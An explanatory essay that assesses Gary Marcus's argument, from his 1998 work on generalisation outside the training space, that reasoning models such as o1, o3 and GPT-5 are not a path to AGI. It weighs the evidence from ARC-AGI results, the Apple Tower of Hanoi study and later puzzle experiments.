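# Gary Marcus's case against reasoning models as a path to AGI

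## Marcus's argument and his response to o1 and o3

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and the founder of a machine-learning company that Uber acquired. He is one of the most prominent sceptics of the view that today's AI systems are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means, roughly, a system that can do any cognitive task a human can. Since September 2024 much of the dispute has been about reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 and extended with o3. Marcus maintains that they have a weakness he described in 1998: neural networks handle problems like those in their training data far better than problems unlike them.

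### What a reasoning model is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, which can then answer questions and carry out tasks in language. An ordinary LLM, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, starts answering immediately. A reasoning model is an LLM trained further to first write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. This further training is largely reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that lead to good results. *OpenAI's o1 "Strawberry"*, a review from the model's launch, quotes OpenAI describing o1 this way. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus considers the science far from settled on whether these steps amount to reasoning in the human sense.

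Long chains of thought use extra computing power while a model is answering, which engineers call test-time compute. This differs from pure scaling, the hypothesis that more data and computing power, with no new kind of design, will lead to AGI. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) declared pure scaling a failure. He called test-time compute the next thing to try to scale, useful on some kinds of problems but probably not enough. Because his case against pure scaling does not by itself cover o1 and o3, Marcus relies on the older argument against them.

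### The 1998 argument

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, challenged psychologists who hoped to explain the mind through networks of simple connected units, without symbols or variables. A variable is a placeholder, so the rule "copy x" works for any x, even a new one. People use such rules freely. After "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", they can complete "a blicket is a ..." without knowing what a blicket is. Marcus argued that the popular networks of the day could not learn to do this from examples.

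To make the claim exact, Marcus defined a "training space". If every input consists of a fixed number of yes-or-no features, a new input lies inside the training space when each of its feature values appeared somewhere in training, even if the combination is new, and outside it when even one value never appeared. Researchers now use the looser term "distribution shift" for a difference between a model's training and test examples, and they call examples beyond the training range "out of distribution".

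*Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2003), gives the clearest illustration. A network was trained to return the same four binary digits it received. Its training examples were all even numbers, such as 1010, 0100 and 1110, so the last digit was always 0. When tested on 1111, the network generally returned 1110, whereas people answer 1111.

The 1998 experiment used a larger network, with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. The network learned to copy strings when Marcus trained it on all 1,024 possible ones. When he trained it only on even numbers, it failed to copy odd ones. Given a string of ones, it output a 0 as the last digit. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples did not help.

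The cause lies in back-propagation, the procedure that adjusts the strength, or weight, of each connection after each example. For a connection from unit *a* to output unit *j*, the rule is:

change in weight = learning rate × (target *j* − output *j*) × output *j* × (1 − output *j*) × activation of *a*

The last input digit is always 0 in training. The learning rule multiplies each weight change by the activation of the sending unit, so the connections from the last input unit keep their random starting values. The formula for output *j* doesn't refer to any other output, so what the other nine output units learn about copying doesn't affect the tenth. The tenth is trained only on examples whose right answer is 0, and it learns to output 0. Marcus did not call this a mistake. The probability of a final 1 in the training data is exactly zero, so the network's inference is statistically reasonable,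 although people make a different one.

To test whether more experience would fix this failure, Marcus first trained a network to copy all the numbers, both odd and even, and then taught it to reverse strings using only even numbers. It still could not reverse the odd ones, because it had seen their last digit only when copying.

Some of Marcus's evidence about people was informal, since he asked adults what they would answer. The infant studies he describes are stronger evidence. Seven-month-olds heard two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga na ga", then paid more attention to entirely new syllables when they broke the pattern than when they kept it. Marcus also conceded that people do not always generalise so freely. In one experiment on pointing with a computer mouse, people who adapted to false feedback at one spot carried little of the adjustment over to distant spots.

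The psychologist Jeffrey Elman, whose network was among Marcus's targets, replied by demonstrating that the network could generalise to new cases. Marcus answered that Elman had picked a task that was inside the training space and allowed several inputs to share an output. Copying is harder because every new input needs a new output. Marcus seems to have been right on this narrow point.

Marcus's 1998 proof covers feedforward networks, simple recurrent networks and, by extension, any network that trains each connection independently. He never claimed that all neural networks must fail. He described one that would succeed by moving a single small copying unit along the string one digit at a time, but he counted it as symbol manipulation in disguise. Present-day LLMs use a later design, the transformer, which applies the same weights at every position in a text. In that respect it is closer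 to the moving copier than to the network that failed, so the proof does not directly apply to it. That systems which learn from examples will be weak outside the range of those examples is therefore a conjecture for LLMs, and only tests on the new models can confirm it. Marcus's wording has softened accordingly, from saying in 1998 that the networks "cannot" generalise outside the training space to saying in December 2024 that neural networks "tend to be better" inside the distribution than outside it.

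### From a failed copy to "not a path to AGI"

Even if the conjecture is true of o1 and o3, it does not follow that reasoning models are no path to AGI. A model with a wide enough training range might rarely encounter anything outside it, or a developer might add a component that supplies the missing rule. The inference also requires the premise that situations no training set covers will keep arising, and that more training, longer chains of thought and tools will not enable models to handle them.

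Marcus defends the first half of that premise by pointing out that developers can create almost unlimited practice material for mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate problems and check the answers, but not for the open-ended real world. The second half is harder for him to defend because he thinks the right addition would work. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules such as logic or program code. If an LLM learns to write a program and run it, the combined system has something like the variables he was asking for in 1998. Such a system might reach AGI without proving him wrong, so his thesis is both harder to refute and less informative than it first appears.

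Measurement is also a problem. In the copying experiment, anyone can tell which inputs lie outside the training space, but nobody can tell with confidence for a model trained on a large share of the internet. After such a model succeeds or fails, it is tempting to classify the input to suit one's theory.

### The reaction to o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. In his first comments, according to The Decoder's *Users share initial reactions to OpenAI's new "o1" AI model*, Marcus called the model impressive but no breakthrough towards general AI. He complained that OpenAI had given few details of how it worked and only some of its benchmark results. He also doubted OpenAI's suggestion that a model that does well after seconds of thinking would do extraordinarily well after a month. He wrote that he had seen no data showing that a week made a massive difference over a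 minute.

In a follow-up post, Marcus added the point that became central to his case. o1 seemed to depend heavily on synthetic data, or machine-generated training examples, which are easier to produce in some fields than in others. It did best in fields where they are easy to produce, like parts of mathematics.

Others who tried o1 at the time held views close to Marcus's. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2024), compared working with it to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". Tao found that o1 needed many hints and did not come up with the key ideas itself. But he also saw improvement, placing earlier models closer to an actually incompetent student. Marcus's comments on o1 mostly did not address that improvement.

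### The December 2024 demonstration of o3

Three months later OpenAI showed o3 in a live broadcast. Most attention went to its results on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests by the AI researcher François Chollet. An ARC puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no specialist knowledge. Chollet meant them to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, so they were about as close to a direct test of Marcus's conjecture as was available.

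Ordinary LLMs had done terribly on the ARC-AGI puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet's analysis for ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. On 100 puzzles that the foundation had kept from the public, o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. This partly answers Marcus's doubt about longer thinking, although 12 points is a modest gain for that much more computation. The gain also came from sampling 1,024 attempts per puzzle instead of six, which is not the same as one long train of thought.

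Marcus replied the day after the broadcast in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*. He called the best results "truly impressive" and the advances on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath major, but objected that OpenAI had chosen what to show and that almost no outsider had tried the model. The demo covered only mathematics, programming and one style of puzzle, he argued, for which developers could prepare large amounts of synthetic training data in advance. He saw no evidence that o3 worked reliably on open-ended problems, and no attempt to test whether it did. He also said he was not claiming that AGI would never come, and he soon backed his scepticism with a public bet against Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI.

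ARC Prize's own account supports some of Marcus's criticism. OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75% of the public ARC training puzzles, and the foundation had no version without that training for comparison, so nobody could say how much of the score came from practice on the format. Chollet wrote that o3 was not AGI, that it still failed some very easy tasks, and that a forthcoming harder version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, might cut its score to under 30% while a smart person would get over 95%. Marcus quoted these caveats and criticized o3's fans for not reading that far. He did not quote the rest of Chollet's verdict, which bears on the question Marcus cares about most. Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt "to tasks it has never encountered before" and that it fixed a fundamental limitation of LLMs.

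Chollet did agree with Marcus about pure scaling. He argued that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced these scores, and that further progress would need new ideas. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, treating each as a rough program written in ordinary language, while a second model judged which were promising. He warned that these judgments might be wrong on problems unlike the training data, because o3 could not run its "programs" and check the results as it could with real code.

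Later evidence is mixed on Marcus's data explanation for the models' strength in mathematics. Pavlus reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in one shot. The result fits Marcus's account of where these models would be strong, because machines can check answers in mathematics. But no training set contained the solution, and if a new proof counts as within the distribution, so does much of what people call original thought.

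Of Marcus's objections, the one about cost has weakened the most over time. He cited an estimate that o3's most accurate version cost about 1,000 times as much as paying human workers. ARC Prize's revised figures support that estimate, at $4,560 per puzzle for o3 and about $5 for a person. A year later, ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model attempted the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $2.20 each.

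### The old lists of failures

In February 2025 critics cited Marcus's record against him. In January 2020 he had published a set of easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and called them a clear sign that it was time to invest in different approaches. Two years later GPT-3 could answer most of them. He then drew up 15 problems that GPT-3 could not solve, and within about a year GPT-4 could solve most of those. Early in 2025 he asked ChatGPT for a table of the US states with their population, area and median income, found that some states were missing, and went on to similar requests, such as counting the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. But he had used the free version, which ran on GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model that was by then nine months old. When a critic put his questions to o1, it included all 50 states, filled in the extra columns correctly, and repeated none of the errors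 Marcus had listed.

Marcus does not appear to have answered the criticism point by point, though he and the critic discussed it on X and parted on better terms. Later that month he chose different kinds of examples, citing false statements by systems that use test-time compute, including a confident report from xAI's Grok 3 of an earthquake near Billings, Montana, that had not happened.

The reply seriously weakens arguments that treat a particular failure as proof that the whole approach has reached its limit. Bigger models of the same general kind had solved most of the problems on two lists, and a reasoning model solved the third. The reply does less to weaken the distribution-shift thesis, which predicts that failures will occur somewhere but not where. One successful run through a few table-making questions cannot rule out such failures. Chollet has also warned that developers train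 away mistakes once they become famous, and that a slightly different prompt can bring the same kind of mistake back. A fair test therefore needs problems that are chosen in advance and kept hidden.

### Was o3 AGI?

OpenAI released o3 to the public on April 16, 2025, and the economist Tyler Cowen declared it "AGI, seriously". He offered no definition beyond knowing it when he saw it. Marcus objected in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* that the people who coined the term had defined it, and that Cowen had neither used their definition nor argued against it. The piece was personal in tone, with talk of bullying and intellectual laziness, but Marcus had the stronger argument, since o3 was plainly not AGI by the usual definition. Even the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, an optimist about AI, would only call it "jagged" AGI, strong on some tasks and weak on closely related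 ones. A day later Cowen wrote that he did not mind if others preferred not to use the term.

Of the evidence Marcus collected, one item goes straight back to 1998. Colin Fraser, another sceptic, tested o3 on adding integers and found it right about 87% of the time. Addition, like copying, is a rule that holds for every input, and a system that had the rule should not miss one time in eight. (People doing sums in their heads miss too, of course, and they do have the rule.)

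The other evidence concerned hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Transluce, a company that studies how models reason, published a long series of examples from o3, and Marcus took them as confirmation that models were still unreliable after the new training. The examples do show that, but like the Montana earthquake, they are individual cases and cannot show whether reasoning models hallucinate more or less often than earlier models.

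### ARC-AGI-2 and after

The strongest result for Marcus's case came from ARC-AGI-2, the hidden test that Chollet had promised. When ARC Prize ran the released o3 on it in April 2025, the model scored about 3%, far below both the 60% average for ordinary people and the ceiling of 30% that Chollet had suggested. On the original ARC-AGI, o3 scored 53% at its medium setting. These scores are not strictly comparable with those from the December broadcast, because OpenAI confirmed that the released model was a different version, and attempts at the highest setting mostly failed to finish. Still, Marcus had told readers of the demo to watch for a weaker public product.

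The advantage did not last. By the end of 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 competition passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize, and that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's system earned the score offline, on hidden puzzles.

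*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of these systems, which scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an LLM each write a program to transform the grids, run it and test it, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. This removes the weakness Chollet saw in o3, because running the code shows whether it reproduces the example grids. Marcus could fairly claim the system as a neurosymbolic design, but it is also an LLM with tools, built on an openly available model, and he said that path would not be enough.

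Teams that spend a year on one puzzle format are not showing general intelligence, so ARC-AGI-3, the successor test launched in March 2026, may be more telling. It puts a system into small interactive games without stating the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for that general-purpose model in September 2026, under a standard set-up that lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% according to Faisal, but with an adapter that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains. The games are still far from the open-ended work that Marcus asked about in 2024, so a perfect score does not settle that question, but it is hard to argue that a developer could have drilled a model on these problems in advance.

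## The Apple puzzle study and the dispute over it

In June 2025 a team at Apple tested whether reasoning models can keep following a simple rule as a puzzle gets longer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Marcus's post about the study drew more than 150,000 readers, a record for his newsletter.

### The design

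The team distrusted the usual mathematics tests, because models may have seen the questions in training. The models they tried did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better in 2025. So they turned to four puzzles that they could make larger or smaller while the rules stayed the same:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
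- **Checker Jumping:** swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a single checker of the other colour.
- **River Crossing:** take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of lettered blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

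The team mainly compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. It also ran OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. No model could use tools. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move meant failure.

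### The results

Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes, depending on puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. On Tower of Hanoi, the collapse came at about 8 disks. Claude solved the 7-disk version in a little under 80% of attempts but almost never solved the 8-disk version.

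The reasoning models also began writing shorter chains of thought near the point of collapse, though they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

Marcus and the Apple team put the most emphasis on what happened when the prompt included the solution procedure, so that a model only had to carry it out. Accuracy barely changed on either Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. The Hanoi result is more convincing, because the "algorithm" for Checker Jumping was a general search that tries every legal move and backs up when it gets stuck, which leaves nearly all the work of finding the solution to the model.

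Puzzle difficulty depended on more than the number of moves. Models were nearly perfect on 5-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11, typically at around the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so few appeared in the models' training data. This explanation is the closest the study comes to Marcus's point about distribution shift, but it is a guess, since the team could not inspect that data.

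### How small errors add up

A Hanoi puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Eight disks take 255 moves and twelve take 4,095. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of a flawless solution is *p* multiplied by itself once per move:

chance of success = *p*^(2^*n* − 1)

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
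|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right will therefore almost always fail at 12 disks, and we cannot tell from its score alone whether it understood the puzzle. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separate planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They argue that the models Apple tested had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, and that their later failures were in execution.

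That seems partly right, but the simple formula does not fit Apple's numbers. If accuracy per move stayed the same, a model that solves 7 disks 80% of the time should solve 8 disks about 64% of the time. Claude's success rate fell almost to zero. Its first wrong move at 8 disks also tended to come around move 40 or 50, although it could usually complete all 127 moves of the 7-disk puzzle. So its accuracy per move must have dropped as the puzzle grew. A constant error rate would also not explain why the models wrote less.

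Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step falls over a long task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked for a running total as new words came in. Models without a chain of thought made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier mistakes. But this effect disappeared in the reasoning models they tested, so it probably does not explain Apple's results.

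Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer another explanation. They argue that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up in proportion to the length of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy would then stay near 100% for short tasks and fall steeply for long ones. They gave three reasoning models an explicit algorithm and asked for the opening moves of a 10-disk Hanoi puzzle, with the disks relabelled at random to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy collapsed again, and the decline matched the curve from their theory. They conclude that the collapse comes from accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning.

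The fit is good evidence against a sudden loss of understanding, though a curve with two adjustable parameters cannot establish the mechanism by itself. On ordinary addition, the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it worked when Raju and Netrapalli made the model follow one fixed method. They suspect that the model otherwise uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. This exception helps Marcus's case, as do o3's mistakes in adding integers.

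### What Marcus concluded

In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the study "pretty devastating". He presented it as an extension of his 1998 argument to the newest models, and the Apple team cites *The Algebraic Mind* when calling for more research on symbol manipulation. He wrote that if a billion-dollar system cannot solve a puzzle that Herbert Simon solved with AI in 1957, the chances that models like Claude or o3 will reach AGI seem "truly remote". He still expected LLMs to be useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least the next decade.

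Marcus also pointed out that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks too, which weakens the argument. He answered that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, and that nobody wants an AGI that makes basic arithmetic mistakes.

It is reasonable to want that from a machine, but it is a different standard from matching people. If AGI only has to match people, then failing where people also fail does not count against a model. If AGI also requires the reliability of a calculator, the Apple results are damaging, but a model could fall short of that standard while matching people at everything they do. Marcus's stronger evidence is that the models did not benefit from being given the algorithm. Mirzadeh made the same point to him, saying that the team had never argued that humans have no limits, and that what mattered was that the models' process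 was "not logical and intelligent".

### A joke with some sound points

Two of the main objections reached a wide audience through a comment that began as a joke but was shared as a serious rebuttal. The comment, Lawsen's (2025) *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing and originally listed the model as first author. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's later explanation that the comment was meant as "obvious satire", but that a researcher in the field said many real conference submissions were about as good.

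In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed Lawsen's comment as "an error-ridden joke". The first version gave the wrong number of tokens per move and assumed that a model had to rewrite its whole list of moves at every step, which put the length limit suspiciously close to the observed collapse. Lawsen corrected both errors. One of the comment's objections is plainly right, regardless of how the comment originated.

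A model cannot write out a solution longer than its token limit. At Lawsen's corrected figure of 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over Apple's limit. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus accepted that the team should have dealt with this, but noted that the models had already failed at 8 disks. An 8-disk solution takes 255 moves, or only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit does not explain those failures. Lawsen concedes in the corrected comment that the collapse comes well before the limit, and argues instead that models choose to stop early, citing an output in which a model said it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This may explain some failures on the largest puzzles and some of the drop in effort, but it does not explain wrong moves near the start of an 8-disk solution.

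In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks. To test whether random token selection caused the collapse, they also made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most likely token. It still collapsed at 8 disks, slightly earlier than before. This rules out random selection as the main cause, but not the kind of noise that Raju and Netrapalli describe, because the most likely token can itself be wrong.

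Lawsen's best point is that Apple's River Crossing test included puzzles with no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple counted every attempt at these as a failure, so even a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have scored zero. In *Seven replies*, Marcus doesn't answer this point, except to acknowledge that probably none of the four puzzles is perfect.

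Apple's revision fixes the problem by limiting River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. The team explains that larger puzzles need a bigger boat and so become a different kind of problem, but it never says outright that the original larger puzzles were impossible. It argues, correctly for the models it tested, that its main finding survives because those models were already failing at three pairs, which is solvable.

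Marcus agreed that bigger models might do better, and mentioned a report that o3-pro could solve at least one of the puzzles some of the time. But he worried that nobody can know in advance which model is big enough for which problem. A model that succeeds with 6 disks gives "the illusion of mastery" and then fails with 8.

Later results support both sides. Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps of their adding task a model could complete in one response while getting the right total at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Their formula explains why the differences are so large. A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate has an even chance of completing about 693. A cut in the error rate that is barely noticeable on a short test can therefore make a task ten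 times as long feasible. This undermines any claim that Apple had found a fixed limit, but Marcus's practical complaint still holds, because users discover the new limit only when the model fails.

### Does solving the puzzle with code prove Marcus right?

The most interesting objection is that the models can solve these puzzles by writing a program. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had tested, for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure their accuracy precisely.

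Marcus called the models' use of code "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", because code is symbolic and the models cannot reliably solve the puzzles without it. He compared Apple's test to a mathematics exam that requires students to integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. Shojaee and colleagues use the same analogy.

This is sound as an engineering claim. A program that runs on a conventional computer executes long procedures far more reliably than an LLM does, and the combination beats the LLM alone. But Marcus counts failure without code as evidence against neural networks and success with code as evidence for symbols, so almost any result on Tower of Hanoi would support him. Moreover, a neural network wrote the program without help, and a procedure that works for any number of disks *n* is just the sort of general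 rule with a variable that Marcus has long said such networks struggle to learn.

Marcus replies that the model may only be retrieving code it has seen. This is a fair reply for the Tower of Hanoi, because programs that solve it are all over the web, and it suggests two results that would count against him. The first is a model that writes correct programs for newly invented puzzles with no published solution. Marcus could still say that symbols did the work, but he would have to give up the idea that the network was merely retrieving code. The program-writing system that did well on ARC-AGI-2 already comes close to this result, though only on a puzzle format its builders had prepared for. The second is a model that reliably carries out thousands of moves of an unfamiliar procedure without code. This would count directly against his claim that these models cannot be trusted to run an algorithm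 as the problem grows.

### Later tests of the puzzles

Marcus predicted that scores of papers would reinforce Apple's results. Several later papers reported the same kind of collapse, but their explanations for it differ from Apple's and from each other's.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, come closest to agreeing with Marcus. To rule out output length as the cause of failure, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from 4 disks and often looping through legal moves without making progress. This suggests that planning was part of the problem, at least when the model wasn't given a strategy. The evidence is fairly thin because they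 tested only one model, with ten trials per size.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested River Crossing using only solvable puzzles, by contrast, Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. A boat that size makes the puzzle easier than the number of pairs suggests, because one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Gemini also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple had used for its two- and three-pair puzzles, so the early failures Apple reported there were probably due to limitations of the models it tested.

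Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got through a 20-disk Hanoi puzzle, more than a million moves, without a single mistake. Their system makes a separate call to an LLM for every move and shows it only what it needs for that move. It discards answers that look suspicious, such as badly formatted ones, and keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

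*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and an answer needs a lead of four votes to be accepted, a step goes wrong about once in 100 million times, so the chance of finishing all million steps is roughly 99%. Small models without a chain of thought were good enough.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs cannot follow the Hanoi rule at all. Marcus could reply that people had divided up the task in advance and an ordinary program kept track of the votes and the disks, so the reliability came from outside the network. It seems that the network could apply the rule but needed outside help to do so a million times in a row.

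Voting works only if a model's errors are scattered, but on Checker Jumping they are concentrated in a few steps. In *LEAD* (2026), Pushkin and Abbé, both affiliated with Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, gave newer reasoning models a full strategy for the puzzle and asked them for one move at a time, without tools. Most steps were nearly error-free, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the wrong answer. These steps appeared at 12 checkers of each colour for o4-mini and at 15 for GPT-5.2.

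The models usually picked the right move and then copied the board incorrectly. In a long run of identical checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Marcus's 1998 experiment also found a failure at copying, but a different one, since these models had certainly seen every symbol involved. Random noise does not explain why the errors keep happening in the same places. They may have more to do with how the puzzle is written down than with logic. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, but they did not test it.

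They did find another remedy. When the votes disagreed, they had the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then pooled the predictions for the move in question. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini's success rate rose from zero to 76%. GPT-5.2 reached 80% with 17 of each, which takes 323 moves. Different models also failed at largely different steps, which suggests that each model has its own hard steps and that no single barrier stops them all. GPT-5.2 is the newest model in any of these tests, and Pushkin and Abbé ran it at a low reasoning setting, so its failures are weak evidence of where the GPT-6 models of late 2026 would fail.

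## GPT-5 and the claim of vindication

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, two months after the Apple study. Within two days, Marcus was citing the model's poor reception and a new Arizona State University study as proof that he had been right for nearly 30 years, a claim that was partly correct.

### The launch

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the launch with a picture of the Death Star from a *Star Wars* film. In the broadcast he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4o to a college student, and said that using GPT-5 was like talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". GPT-5 was a family of models, and in ChatGPT a new router sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model.

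Complaints began within hours. Users posted GPT-5's mistakes in counting, simple mathematics and chess, criticized a physics demonstration from the broadcast, and found the router erratic. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. On Polymarket, a betting site, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour.

In *GPT-5*, published on August 9, Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", barely better than xAI's month-old Grok 4 and worse on ARC-AGI-2. He conceded that it was "not a terrible model" and that, in about an hour of use, it had answered several of his first questions correctly and failed badly only on images. He wrote that the prediction he got "most deeply wrong" was that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something truly remarkable.

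The post conflates three claims that need different evidence: that GPT-5 would disappoint, that pure scaling has failed, and that reasoning models cannot generalize beyond their training data. A product can disappoint because its maker oversold it, and pure scaling could fail while some other kind of training succeeds.

### Disappointing compared with what?

GPT-5 did disappoint people. The forecaster Peter Wildeford reported in *GPT-5* that testers with good track records generally agreed the model was an incremental improvement. The mathematician Daniel Litt, for example, saw no noticeable gain in mathematics.

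Marcus had not quite forecast this, though. About two weeks before the launch, in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, he guaranteed that "minds will be blown" and that the model would be a lot better than GPT-4. He also listed seven weaknesses that would remain, among them hallucinations, unreliable reasoning and stupid errors that are hard to predict. Several did remain. But he had taken nearly the whole list from an essay he wrote about GPT-4 in December 2022, and he told readers that he had only replaced the name. By his own account, people saw GPT-4 as a radical advance. If the same list also fits a disappointing model, its accuracy is little evidence of whether progress has slowed.

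Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 rather than with the previous month's models. By one measure, the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by a factor of 25, while GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 by a factor of 36. GPT-4 came about 33 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 about 29 months after GPT-4, so task length doubled roughly every six months in both periods. Epoch AI warns that its wider comparison of benchmarks is naive, since it picked tests that were prominent in each period and that the older model struggled with. Still, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 looks about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

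The gains now arrived over several releases. Users in August 2025 already had o1 and o3, so they compared GPT-5 with o3, which had come out in April. Marcus partly accepts this, writing that people might have been fine with an incremental update if Altman had not kept "hinting at the moon".

Altman said the day after the launch that GPT-5's router had been out of order for part of the previous day, which made the model seem much dumber than it was. The outage probably explains some of the early complaints, but not the ARC-AGI-2 result, because testers there choose which version of the model to run.

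### Why GPT-5 did not test pure scaling

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict a huge quantity of text. In post-training, they refine it, including through the reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model. Pure scaling relies mostly on making pre-training bigger. Marcus had declared that approach a failure in February 2025, six months before GPT-5 launched, so the launch could at most have confirmed his view.

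It could not do even that, because GPT-5 was not a scaled-up model. Earlier GPT generations each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the next step on that trend at 10^27 operations. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). This estimate covers only the final training run. The total compute for GPT-5, including experiments, was likely higher.

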